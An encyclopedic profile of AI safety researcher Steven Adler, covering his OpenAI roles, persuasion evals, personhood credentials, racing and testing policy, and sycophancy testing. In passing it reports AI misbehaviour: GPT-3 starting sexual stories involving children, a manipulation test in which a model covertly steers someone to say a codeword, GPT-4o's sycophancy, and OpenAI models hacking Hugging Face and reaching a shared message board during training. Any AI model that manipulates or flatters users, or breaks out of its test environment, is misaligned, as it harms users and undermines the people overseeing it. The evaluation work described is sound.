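# Steven Adler's career in AI safety, at OpenAI and since

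## Education, early career and four years at OpenAI

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher and writer who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from December 2020 to November 2024. He now writes independently about the risks of advanced AI, and in May 2026 he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that writes safety standards for AI companies and grades the companies against them. Each standard is a published list of practices that outsiders can use to judge a company's conduct.

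Most of his work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at any intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. Alignment failures can be small or large, and a familiar small one is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than answer accurately.

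Adler has a bachelor's degree in economics from Brown University and a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech, and he credits his interest in policy and philosophy to competitive debating, according to Roots of Progress Institute's *Steven Adler*. He started the master's, which focused on machine learning, in 2018, according to The Org, a directory of company staff. The Org also lists his early jobs as a consultant at Altman Vilandrie & Company, a product manager at VoloMetrix (a start-up that measured productivity from a company's internal communications) and a senior business analyst at McKinsey, where he worked on growth strategies in AI, software and healthcare.

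After McKinsey, he went to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with academics and civil-society groups, and became its chief of staff. LMU's *Steven Adler, Chief of Staff, Partnership on AI (PAI)* describes a job that combined programme design, financial and strategic planning, and keeping track of what the partner organisations wanted. His background was more in management than in laboratory research, and the first work OpenAI gave him reflected that.

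### Joining OpenAI

Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, the date he gave in a spring 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. In an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted in edited form as *Moral hazard*, he recalls interviewing at OpenAI in 2020 and leading a team there by the spring of 2021. Fortune (2025) likewise reported a stay of four years that ended in late 2024. Cuthbertson (2025), in The Independent's *OpenAI employee ‘terrified’ of AI pace quits ChatGPT creator*, gave March 2022 instead, which is probably when Adler's job title changed. The Org shows that date beside December 2020 and January 2021, without explaining what the dates stand for, and lists two titles for him, technical program manager and product safety lead.

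Adler divides his time at the company into four phases. He led product safety, then the deployment of GPT-4, then tests for dangerous capabilities, and finally did research on AI agents and on readiness for AGI. He gives no exact dates for these moves, but their timing can be estimated from other events. The main product-safety episode was in 2021, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the capability tests followed his work on that model, and his main paper from the last phase appeared in August 2024.

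When Adler joined OpenAI, it had about 180 people, about 30 of them on the team that turned research into products. Within a week or so, his manager, Mira Murati, called to tell him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's chief rivals. More people left over the next two or three months. Adler cautions that he heard the reasons second-hand, but he understood the dispute to be less about selling AI as such than about selling it before the company had the means to govern its use. OpenAI had hired him to manage product safety. He thinks that in other circumstances he would have spent his time on diplomacy between the two camps, but one was already leaving when he arrived.

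### Product safety and the 2021 erotica episode

Product safety means preventing harm and misuse in products already available to customers. In early 2021, OpenAI's main product was access to GPT-3, which outside developers used to build their own applications. GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. OpenAI's terms of service banned some obvious abuses, such as illegal surveillance, but the company had no content policy, and according to Adler, its software for detecting unwanted text was very inaccurate.

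One of his first projects was to make that filter work better without replacing it. Such a filter scores each passage by how likely it is to break the rules, and someone has to choose the score at which text is blocked. A low cut-off blocks innocent text, while a high one lets abuse through. Adler found through experiments that better cut-offs could improve compliance with OpenAI's policies and make the models easier for customers to use. He later worked on a replacement filter, and then on the moderation API, which developers can call to check text automatically.

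In the spring of 2021, Adler's team discovered that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game, in which OpenAI's technology wrote the story together with the player, was producing many sexual fantasies. Some involved children or violent abductions. Rules for users could not have solved the problem alone, because the model started some of these stories itself. According to the DT Next reprint, one analysis classed more than 30 percent of players' conversations as openly lewd. Adler also described the episode to the magazine WIRED and identified the model as GPT-3, according to GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*.

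OpenAI debated for months how much freedom to allow users before banning all erotic uses of its models. Adler says the company was worried about how intensely some users attached themselves to chatbots, not about erotica itself. It feared that such attachment might be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and it had no tools for safely allowing the harmless uses. His explanation accounts for why the ban covered everything, but it fits a little oddly with what the team had found, since sexual stories about children would have required action however the players felt about the chatbot.

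This is Adler's own account, from an essay he wrote four years later objecting to OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content again for verified adults. He does not identify the analysis behind the 30 percent or explain how it sorted conversations. The number suggests how large the problem was for one customer but does not show how people used GPT-3 in general.

OpenAI's rules had loosened in other respects well before 2025. Adler attributes this partly to better tools for telling cases apart, which reduced the need for blanket bans. OpenAI also learned to train safer behaviour into the models themselves, where earlier it had relied on developers to add filters. But Adler also cites competition. If another developer already allowed some use without a safeguard, the extra harm from OpenAI doing the same looked small, and he recalls that this significantly influenced decisions. The reasoning is fair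 for one company on one occasion, but every company can apply it to every other, and Adler fears that safeguards will then disappear one at a time without anybody having decided that they should.

### GPT-4

Adler led the deployment of GPT-4 from shortly before the model finished training until the first approvals for early, limited use. Staff first tried a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is hard to steer, and some wondered whether making models bigger had stopped improving them much. But after further training in following instructions, the model impressed Adler and left him, in his words, "vaguely frightened", less by GPT-4 itself than by where the trend seemed to lead.

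Adler is one of the GPT-4 technical report's many authors. The report describes an unusual part of the launch planning that he also remembers. OpenAI commissioned expert forecasters to predict how a splashy or a quiet release would affect public reception, so that it could estimate how much the launch might speed up the rest of the industry. Adler describes a rift inside OpenAI over the risks of the release. Some colleagues asked whether people could do harm with GPT-4, which more months of testing could help answer. Others worried that the release would start a race, and more testing didn't address their concern because even a perfectly harmless model could start one.

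### Tests for dangerous capabilities

After GPT-4, Adler wanted to work on longer-term questions. Conversations with Jade Leung, later chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, drew him to OpenAI's governance team. There, he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, led the work on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as manipulating people. The evaluations were meant to let people base release decisions on measurements. Until then, Adler says, people had been "reasoning on vibes".

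In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Adler explains how to build a test for a language model. The builder chooses the tasks, defines good performance, and finds a way to tell whether the model achieved it. Repeating the test should give about the same result (internal validity), and the result should track what people care about outside the test (external validity). At the time, most tests for language models were multiple-choice quizzes, because those are easy to write and mark. Adler compares this to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A model can answer questions about manipulation correctly and still be a poor manipulator, or the reverse.

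His team also insisted on keeping the test separate from the "solver", its name for the strategy, prompts and tools a model uses to attempt the test. GPT-3.5, and sometimes GPT-4, would misplace brackets when a task required an answer in JSON, a common data format. A test that failed the model for this would understate the danger, because someone with bad intentions could fix the brackets with a little extra software and then have the dangerous ability in full. With a separate solver, testers can swap in better tools, or another company's model, without changing the tasks or the marking.

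One example of the team's tests is Function Deduction, in which a model has to work out a hidden mathematical function by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. The score depends only on whether the model finds the function, however strange its guesses look. One of the test's builders could solve about 95 percent of the standard problems, with five minutes and 20 turns for each. That person recalls GPT-4 solving roughly half, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 99 percent. The test had separated models well in 2023, but scores that high left little room to measure further improvement.

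Many of the team's tests are public in the "elsuite" folder of OpenAI's evals repository. *Steven Adler*, a profile from the research-training programme MATS, points readers there. Several of the tests measure persuasion. In MakeMeSay, one model plays a manipulator and another plays an unsuspecting person. The manipulator receives a secret codeword and has up to 30 turns of conversation to get the other player to say it without revealing that aim. If the word were "umbrella", the manipulator might complain about the weather and ask what the other player carries on a wet day. Rarer words make the game harder. The manipulator wins if the other player says the word first and cannot afterwards identify it as the codeword. It breaks the rules if it says the word before the other player does.

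The British government has a version of the game for Inspect, its own testing framework, and UK Government BEIS's *MakeMeSay* documents a small trial with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Across 20 games, each with a different codeword of medium or high difficulty, the manipulator won 35 percent, lost 30 percent outright and broke the rules in 20 percent. In the remaining 15 percent, the other player noticed the manipulation. With so few games, seven wins are compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true win rate from about 18 to 57 percent. GPT-4o, which is now two generations old, also played every part, so the trial shows how well it could fool a copy of itself.

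Adler provided research input and project management on at least one of the persuasion tests, Ballots, as did Campbell, Leung and James Aung. Jason Yuan and Noa Nabeshima did most of the design and building of the test, in which a model explains a real Californian ballot measure to a simulated voter while secretly pushing for a yes or no vote.

Researchers now have evidence on external validity, here meaning whether skill at getting somebody to say "umbrella" predicts skill at swinging a vote. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them all on the same fifteen models. The tests included MakeMeSay and another OpenAI test, MakeMePay, in which the model plays a con artist asking for a donation. If the tests measured one underlying ability, they should have ranked the models in much the same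 order, but the rankings agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between pairs of tests was 0.25, leaving out one test whose scores were too unreliable. Seven different models came first across the nine tests.

Refusals explain part of this. A model that refuses to play a con artist gets no money, so it scores the same as one that tries and fails. Dementaviciute and colleagues estimate that refusals lower the agreement by about a quarter, and the refusals fall mostly on the manipulation tasks. A low score on MakeMePay may therefore reflect refusal rather than inability, and the two call for different responses because someone may find a way around the refusals. Even with refusals set aside, the agreement stays weak, so it would be rash for a company to base a decision about manipulation in general on a MakeMeSay score.

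Adler thinks his old team largely succeeded in making capability tests a normal part of releasing a model. But he complains that companies build overlapping tests separately and report the results under different conditions, which he likens to Toyota, Honda and Ford each inventing their own crash-test dummy. His other complaint is that a test can show that a model is dangerous without establishing what anyone should do next. In 2025 he saw good ideas for how to respond, but little political will to act on them.

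### AGI readiness and personhood credentials

The governance team later became the AGI readiness team, which worked under Miles Brundage on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Adler had already co-authored OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic AI systems, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. His main project on the new team began with a practical worry about how a website could know that a visitor is a person if such software can do nearly everything a person does at a computer.

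Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed an answer in *Personhood credentials*. The paper has 32 authors, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, Oxford, MIT and elsewhere, with Adler, Zoë Hitzig and Shrey Jain as the corresponding authors. *Personhood credentials* argued that existing checks either fail against capable AI or ask for too much personal information. AI systems can solve the distorted-letter puzzles known as CAPTCHAs. A selfie with a driving licence reveals the visitor's identity to the website, and AI can fake the picture. Phone numbers are too easy to collect in bulk.

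A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing who that person is. The idea comes from work on anonymous credentials that dates back to the 1980s. It relies on the fact that AI systems could not pass for humans offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography when the paper came out.

The paper doesn't prescribe a design but sketches one that would work. Suppose a woman applies to a state agency with her passport. The agency checks that nobody has already used that passport number to get a credential, and marks the number as used. Her phone creates two mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. She adds the public key to the agency's list of valid keys and keeps the private key to herself. The agency doesn't have to record which key on the list is hers.

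Later she signs up to a discussion site that tries to keep out bots. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the agency's list. The site can check this but can't tell which public key is hers.

Nothing described so far would stop her from opening a thousand accounts, so the phone also computes a "nullifier", a number that depends on her credential and the identity of the site. The formula is n = f(k, s), where k is her secret and s is the site. The same k and s always give the same n, so the site can detect when she signs up again and enforce an account limit or a ban. A dating service has a different s and receives a different n, which nobody can match to the first one. Nobody can recover k from n either.

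This is why the holder stays anonymous even if the agency and the websites collude. If the agency shared its list and the two sites shared their stored numbers, they still couldn't connect her passport with her posts, or her posts with her dating profile. The protection covers only the credential. Websites can still track her through her browser, and a careless agency could weaken her privacy by logging exactly when each key joined the list.

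Adler and colleagues wanted several issuers, each giving one credential per person. A single issuer for everybody would be the strongest defence against fake accounts, but it would also hold an alarming amount of power. Several issuers weaken the defence a little, because someone with credentials from five of them can run five fake accounts. Adler accepts this, since the limit still stops people from running thousands.

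The paper acknowledges several risks. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a scheme built on passports and licences would exclude many of them at first. People might speak less freely if they doubt that they are anonymous, even if the mathematics is sound, and readers might come to dismiss anyone who posts without a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Issuers could secretly issue credentials to people who do not exist, and dishonest websites could use a fake "re-authentication" step to trick users into uploading their identity papers. An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of who holds which credential would also have trouble replacing a lost one.

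The hardest problem may be that people can sell or lend their credentials. Cryptography can show that a credential is genuine, but not that the person using it is the one who earned it. The paper describes the risk of "authentication farms", where people verify an account and pass it to a bot. It proposes short expiry dates, repeated checks and limits on accounts per credential. These measures keep down the number of fakes, but a single well-run fraud remains about as easy as before.

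OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin). World scans people's irises to verify that each is a unique person and pays them in cryptocurrency. The paper discloses the connection and says it endorses no particular system. Its authors disagreed about whether to build on government documents, biometrics or people vouching for one another.

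The variety of issuers they hoped for did not yet exist in spring 2025. Worldcoin had announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, and British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential, but Adler said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the field still had only one large player. He was glad somebody was experimenting and wanted people to have alternatives, including some without biometrics or a currency. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had released agents that operate a computer for a user, and those agents had no standard way to show that they were acting for a real person.

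## Leaving OpenAI and the case against an AGI race

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, not long after the personhood credentials paper, and the company dissolved the AGI readiness team. Adler left in mid-November. When the host of the Cognitive Revolution interview took him for a member of the preparedness team, another OpenAI safety group, Adler replied that his team was AGI readiness. He had earlier worked on the preparedness framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

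Many safety staff left OpenAI that year. Among them were Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

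Adler announced on X on Monday, 27 January 2025, that he had left OpenAI about ten weeks earlier. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a model that seemed to match the best US ones at a fraction of the cost. Altman called the new competition "invigorating" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, the kind of reaction Adler's posts criticized.

The press generally treated his fear as his reason for leaving, which may be right, but Adler didn't say so in the posts they quote. Cuthbertson wrote that he was stepping down "amid concerns" about where AI was heading, and VICE's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quit and Said He's Pretty Terrified* linked the two similarly. In the posts, Adler called his time at OpenAI "a wild ride with lots of chapters", said he would miss many parts of it, and added that the pace of AI development terrified him. He left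 in November, so DeepSeek's success the following January cannot have been a reason, and the end of his team may have been enough to make him leave.

He has since described a change in the company that clearly bothered him, though he doesn't offer it as the reason he left. New employees in his day learned that OpenAI was "not just a research lab" but also had a product arm. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a safety retreat by saying that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab. By Adler's count, only about four of the 60 or 70 people in the room had joined before OpenAI started selling anything.

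### The argument about racing

In his announcement, Adler argued that no lab has a solution to alignment, and that the faster the labs race, the less likely it is that anyone finds one in time. One lab's good intentions don't help much, he said, because rivals can cut corners to catch up, "maybe disastrously", which pushes everybody to go faster. He called this "a really bad equilibrium" and asked the labs to be candid about what regulation would stop it.

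In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose two labs can each test a new model for six months or for a week, and both would prefer that both take six months. A lab that rushes can win customers from one that takes six months, while a lab that waits when the other rushes loses customers without keeping a poorly tested model off the market. So each lab rushes regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get an outcome they like less than if both had taken six months. Adler later named this "regretful racing".

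Adler's claim that nobody has solved alignment has held up. He says people at OpenAI seemed to take it on faith that AI would not improve fast enough to escape their control, and that he never saw a rigorous analysis of AI systems improving themselves. More recently, OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had been able to access what amounted to a shared message board for months.

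The claim that speed makes a solution less likely is easier to dispute. A race also brings money and better models to alignment research, and some problems may only show up in advanced systems. For Adler to be right, racing has to help capabilities more than it helps safety. He gives a reason to think it does in Frazier and Adler (2025), *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler*, a podcast with the law fellow Kevin Frazier. He says companies believe that a lab which falls behind loses its influence over how AI turns out, so they choose safety measures that won't slow them down enough to lose their place at the frontier.

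The argument also assumes that the companies would slow down if they could. Adler thinks this is true of at least some people at OpenAI, and he gives a hypothetical example of why a company might keep quiet. AI companies depend on Nvidia's goodwill for chips. A company that privately favoured tighter limits on chip exports to China would risk that goodwill by saying so first, because a rival could report it to Nvidia. Adler would like the companies to at least tell governments that they feel trapped, but he doubts that they are doing so.

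### A minimum testing period

In April 2025, a news report reproduced by Goldbach (2025) revealed that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its upcoming o3 model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A few days later, on 16 April, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for frontier AI in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*.

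The proposal would set a minimum period for safety-testing a leading model, so that a company could take that long without fear that a rival would release first. In the two-lab example, testing for only a week would no longer be an option. Because a company could let the period pass without doing much testing, Adler also wants minimums for the staff and computing power used in testing, and for the range of dangers the tests cover. He calls the idea "far from a panacea". By September he was speaking of a more modest norm of waiting at least a few weeks, because some useful tests take that long to run.

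A serious objection is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Three months before Adler's post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which recommended earlier testing and monitoring of internal use instead of more testing before release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that holding back public releases can widen the gap between what companies have and what everyone else knows about, leaving society less able to react.

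Adler had worried about this while writing his proposal. His answer is to require meaningful testing before a company uses a new model for its own sensitive work, regardless of when it releases the model to the public. He thinks the most dangerous moment may be when engineers first let the model write code, possibly including the security code that is supposed to contain it. If the same delay applied to internal use, the gap between company and public wouldn't necessarily grow. But this version would be much harder to enforce, because outsiders can see a release but usually can't see what engineers do inside the company.

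### A floor under every company

Anthropic's leaders have popularised the hope of a "race to the top", in which a careful company does well and its rivals copy its safety practices to keep up. Adler wants companies to behave better than their rivals, but in an essay published on 30 April he argued against relying on this, because a race to the top works only if the losers accept defeat. A company that believes winning is vital and sees itself falling behind has a strong reason to take bigger risks, and nothing in the arrangement stops it. Adler wanted governments to "lift up the floor" by setting minimum practices for every company.

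Adler points out that car makers have a standard crash test in which the car hits a wall at 35 miles an hour. AI companies can choose the equivalent of 10 miles an hour and report that the car was fine, so a useful minimum standard has to specify how hard to test as well as what to test for. He also checked which companies had voluntarily promised a demanding test that involves specially retraining the model, and which were running it. He found that companies often fell short of their promises, though sometimes perhaps only because people used the same name for different things.

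He also saw merit in SB 1047, a California bill that would have left companies more freedom. It would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan, and allowed the state to hold them liable if they acted unreasonably and their model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. Adler doubts the company would have supported a federal version either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

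Frazier argued against rushing into such rules. He said AI already helps with new building materials and disaster detection, and that lawmakers should collect evidence of costs and benefits before they restrict it. Adler agreed about the evidence, but said companies weigh the costs to themselves rather than to society, and neglect some precautions that cost next to nothing. He also warned that "quite a lot of untruth can hide" in the statement that there is no evidence, when the companies best placed to produce it have reasons not to look. This is a good argument for compulsory testing, which produces evidence, but a weaker one for rules about what a company must do with the results.

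The idea of minimum safety standards has since gained support. The New York legislator Alex Bores made a similar case for his state's RAISE Act, pointing to New York's minimum standards for cybersecurity. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he says that companies have broken voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proposal for regulating frontier AI, and Anthropic's included a government testing regime modelled on aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure danger. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testing in July still depended on companies volunteering access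 to their models, and evaluators had to stay on good terms with the companies to get it.

### "Contain and verify"

One objection to rules that bind only American companies is that China will overtake those companies. The Institute for Law & AI describes and rejects a version of this argument in which the first nation to build smarter-than-human AI will dominate the world, possibly forever, so the United States has to race.

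Adler thinks "race" is the wrong word because AI development continues after one country reaches AGI, unlike a game of Connect Four, which ends when somebody gets four in a row. In *Contain and verify*, published in May 2025, he gives the example of a Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time, which would be a grave threat even if the American system were better. The United States would therefore have to stop China from ever reaching certain capabilities ("contain") and be able to confirm that China had given up trying ("verify"). China has the same interest in containing the United States.

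A technical lead may also be easy to lose. According to Adler, no frontier company believes it could stop a sufficiently determined Chinese government from stealing its models. He thinks methods for checking that another country is not building AGI are badly under-researched. Since a country would need such methods even after "winning", he argues that the US and China may as well develop them now and use them to avoid the race. He also wants both countries to agree on safety standards and make the world less vulnerable to powerful AI. A month earlier, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025), co-written by his former manager, had made a related case, urging President Trump to strike an AI deal with China.

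One reader objected that China has no reason to yield. Adler suggested that countries could agree to develop powerful AI only as an international collaboration, so each would give up only building it alone. China would be conceding less, but each side would still need to know that the other had no secret project. Frazier objected that China might happily agree to stop frontier development and then win by spreading its cheap, open models around the world. Adler replied that this assumes the United States was giving up a victory, when building AI smarter than any human would be extremely dangerous even without a rival. That is a reason to stop, but it doesn't address the commercial advantage Frazier had in mind.

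Adler is somewhat encouraged by the two countries' understanding to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. He thinks that agreement was easy to reach because neither side had much to gain from cheating. The perceived gain from cheating on an AGI deal is enormous, so such a deal would depend much more on verification. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still lists verification technology among the things governments should help develop.

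### Counting the state AI bills

In the summer of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, in the budget package known as the "Big Beautiful Bill". Supporters of the ban said that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, enough to hobble innovation. Adler went through the bills included in that count and reviewed existing analyses of them. He published the results on 1 July as *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*.

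He found that roughly 40 percent of the bills weren't really about AI, and many barely mentioned it. Of the rest, about 90 percent imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. Starting from 1,000 bills, that leaves 600 about AI, of which about 60 set requirements for developers. Adler estimated that at most about 40 would matter for frontier AI in a given year. About 80 percent of state bills never become law, so if these fared like the others, perhaps eight would pass.

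The percentages are rough, but other counts support the same conclusion. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, considered only a few dozen of the bills substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), which also cited Adler's analysis. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counted roughly 100 new laws from 2025, in 38 states.

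A small number of laws could still cause trouble if they conflict, or if one large state sets a bad rule for everybody. *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, in Ball's own newsletter Hyperdimensional, later called a "true patchwork" of state laws likely. Adler answers that critics should point to the contradictions instead of implying them with a big number. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on the day his essay appeared, so the essay can hardly have decided the matter. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, still cited "1,200" bills later when he argued for federal rules that would override the states', according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*.

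### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics dismiss warnings like Adler's as advertising, since a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In 2023, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared AI executives to people shouting "hold me back!", in an essay quoted by Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. He thought the dramatic warnings hid the harms AI was already doing. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* likewise calls the executives' warnings as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction.

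Adler answered the charge in a 2026 essay, *AI safety warnings are not marketing hype*, and had already addressed it in the Cognitive Revolution interview. OpenAI staff had been posting excitedly about how well new models did the company's own programming work, and many readers assumed they were promoting the product. Adler knew many of these people and didn't believe they were. He allowed that there might be some hype, but asked what the world should do if the claims were also partly true.

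That is the better part of his answer, because a company can profit from a warning that is also correct. His personal knowledge of the staff is harder for a stranger to rely on. His stronger example is OpenAI and Anthropic's finding that their 2025 models, without safeguards, could help someone with an ordinary science education do much more harm with biological or chemical weapons. Adler thinks OpenAI would have preferred the opposite conclusion, since this one required it to add protections. The marketing theory also doesn't explain well why former employees ask for laws that their old company opposes.

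Frazier pressed him on a related complaint, that GPT-5 had come out without catastrophe. Adler said that nobody had expected GPT-5 to cause human extinction. He added that criminals were already using Anthropic's Claude for large cyberattacks and extortion, and that safeguards may have prevented other harm. The last point is reasonable but hard to test, because an absence of harm can mean either that safeguards worked or that the danger was exaggerated.

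### The amicus brief in Musk v. OpenAI

While Adler was proposing rules for the whole industry, he was also trying to preserve a constraint on OpenAI, its control by a nonprofit. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the original mission. By then OpenAI wanted a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

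On 11 April 2025, Adler and eleven other former employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a case offer information or arguments that may help the judge. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). The brief's central claim was that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

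Speaking for himself, Adler says OpenAI promised this control and people relied on the promise when they decided to work there. His own job interviews included questions about OpenAI's charter. He especially liked its "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a suitably responsible project that was close to AGI and help it instead. The clause was a promise not to race, and a board that answered to shareholders would have struggled to keep it. Adler concedes that OpenAI could not carry it out alone, because the other company would have to accept the help.

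According to Particle's *Former OpenAI Employees Back Musk's Lawsuit Against For-Profit Transition*, OpenAI answered that nonprofit oversight would remain and that the company needed the restructuring to raise money. Adler thought OpenAI was "hiding the ball" when it stressed that the nonprofit would survive and be well funded. A rich nonprofit could pay for charitable work in education or science without having any control over how OpenAI builds AGI, and he doubted that any amount of money could make up for losing that control. He argued that nobody would have needed to remove the nonprofit's control if it had not been restraining the business.

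The judge refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal questions then before the court, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. Adler and several of the others had meanwhile signed an open letter against the conversion, less than two weeks after the filing, Fortune reported. In early May, OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The former employees may have added to the pressure, but state officials had far more power to block the deal, and Adler himself points to the California attorney general's objections.

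OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company's shares and appoints its directors. Formally, this preserved the nonprofit control that the brief had defended. Adler had said in September that he did not expect the final arrangement to have a strong public mission, given how much OpenAI depended on investors and computing suppliers who wanted a profit.

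Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and he asked the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI said nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

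Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). The jury found only that he had missed the three-year time limit (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict left open whether OpenAI had broken the promise that Adler says drew him to the company.

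## Testing and criticising ChatGPT from outside

Adler published twelve posts in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, between early April and mid-August 2025. In several he made the policy arguments about racing and minimum testing, while others were closer to his old job. In one he described an afternoon playing a rogue AI in a crisis simulation. In another he warned that many developers could soon offer AI that helps build bioweapons, and in two he reported experiments on ChatGPT.

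He is also a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, which supports people who write about technological progress. His profile there lists his subject as "how to make AI go better". At MATS he mentors people who are learning to do safety research. He is interested in which abilities or tendencies make an AI system dangerous, how to detect them, and how to reduce the danger without losing the benefits. For example, he is curious whether companies could agree on a standard way to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Governments or a group of companies might then be able to hold every lab to that standard.

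As an outsider, Adler can't see OpenAI's internal tests or its data on users. But anyone can use ChatGPT, and in 2025 he tried to find out how much he could learn from using it.

### The sycophancy test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The chatbot became so eager to please that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

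Part of the cause was probably that OpenAI had started using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers to train the model. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for thumbs-up ratings learns to agree more. The software developer Simon Willison, who went through OpenAI's explanation, was surprised that the company had only just begun using the ratings this way after collecting them for a couple of years. He had also suspected that ChatGPT's memory, which lets earlier conversations influence new ones, played a part. OpenAI said that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

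Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its automated tests and its A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions of a product, overrule the "vibe checks" of people who had tried the model. This is slightly awkward for Adler, who used to complain that his colleagues were "reasoning on vibes", because the vibe checks were right. The measurements were wrong because none of them covered sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted OpenAI's admission that its pre-release tests included none for it.

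In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), Adler wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He also wanted to know what such tests would have shown, and whether withdrawing the update had solved the problem. He used sycophancy tests that Anthropic had put online for free in 2023, and later told Frazier that running them cost about 20 cents and took him an hour.

In a typical test of this kind, the tester asks a model the same question with and without a hint of what the user thinks. Suppose the model chooses answer A 50 percent of the time when the user gives no opinion, and 80 percent of the time when the user favours A. The user's opinion has shifted the answer by 30 percentage points, although it is no evidence of which answer is right. A model that always contradicts the user also fails, because the user's opinion still decides its answer. Sycophancy is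 therefore harder to correct than it sounds, since a developer can overcorrect.

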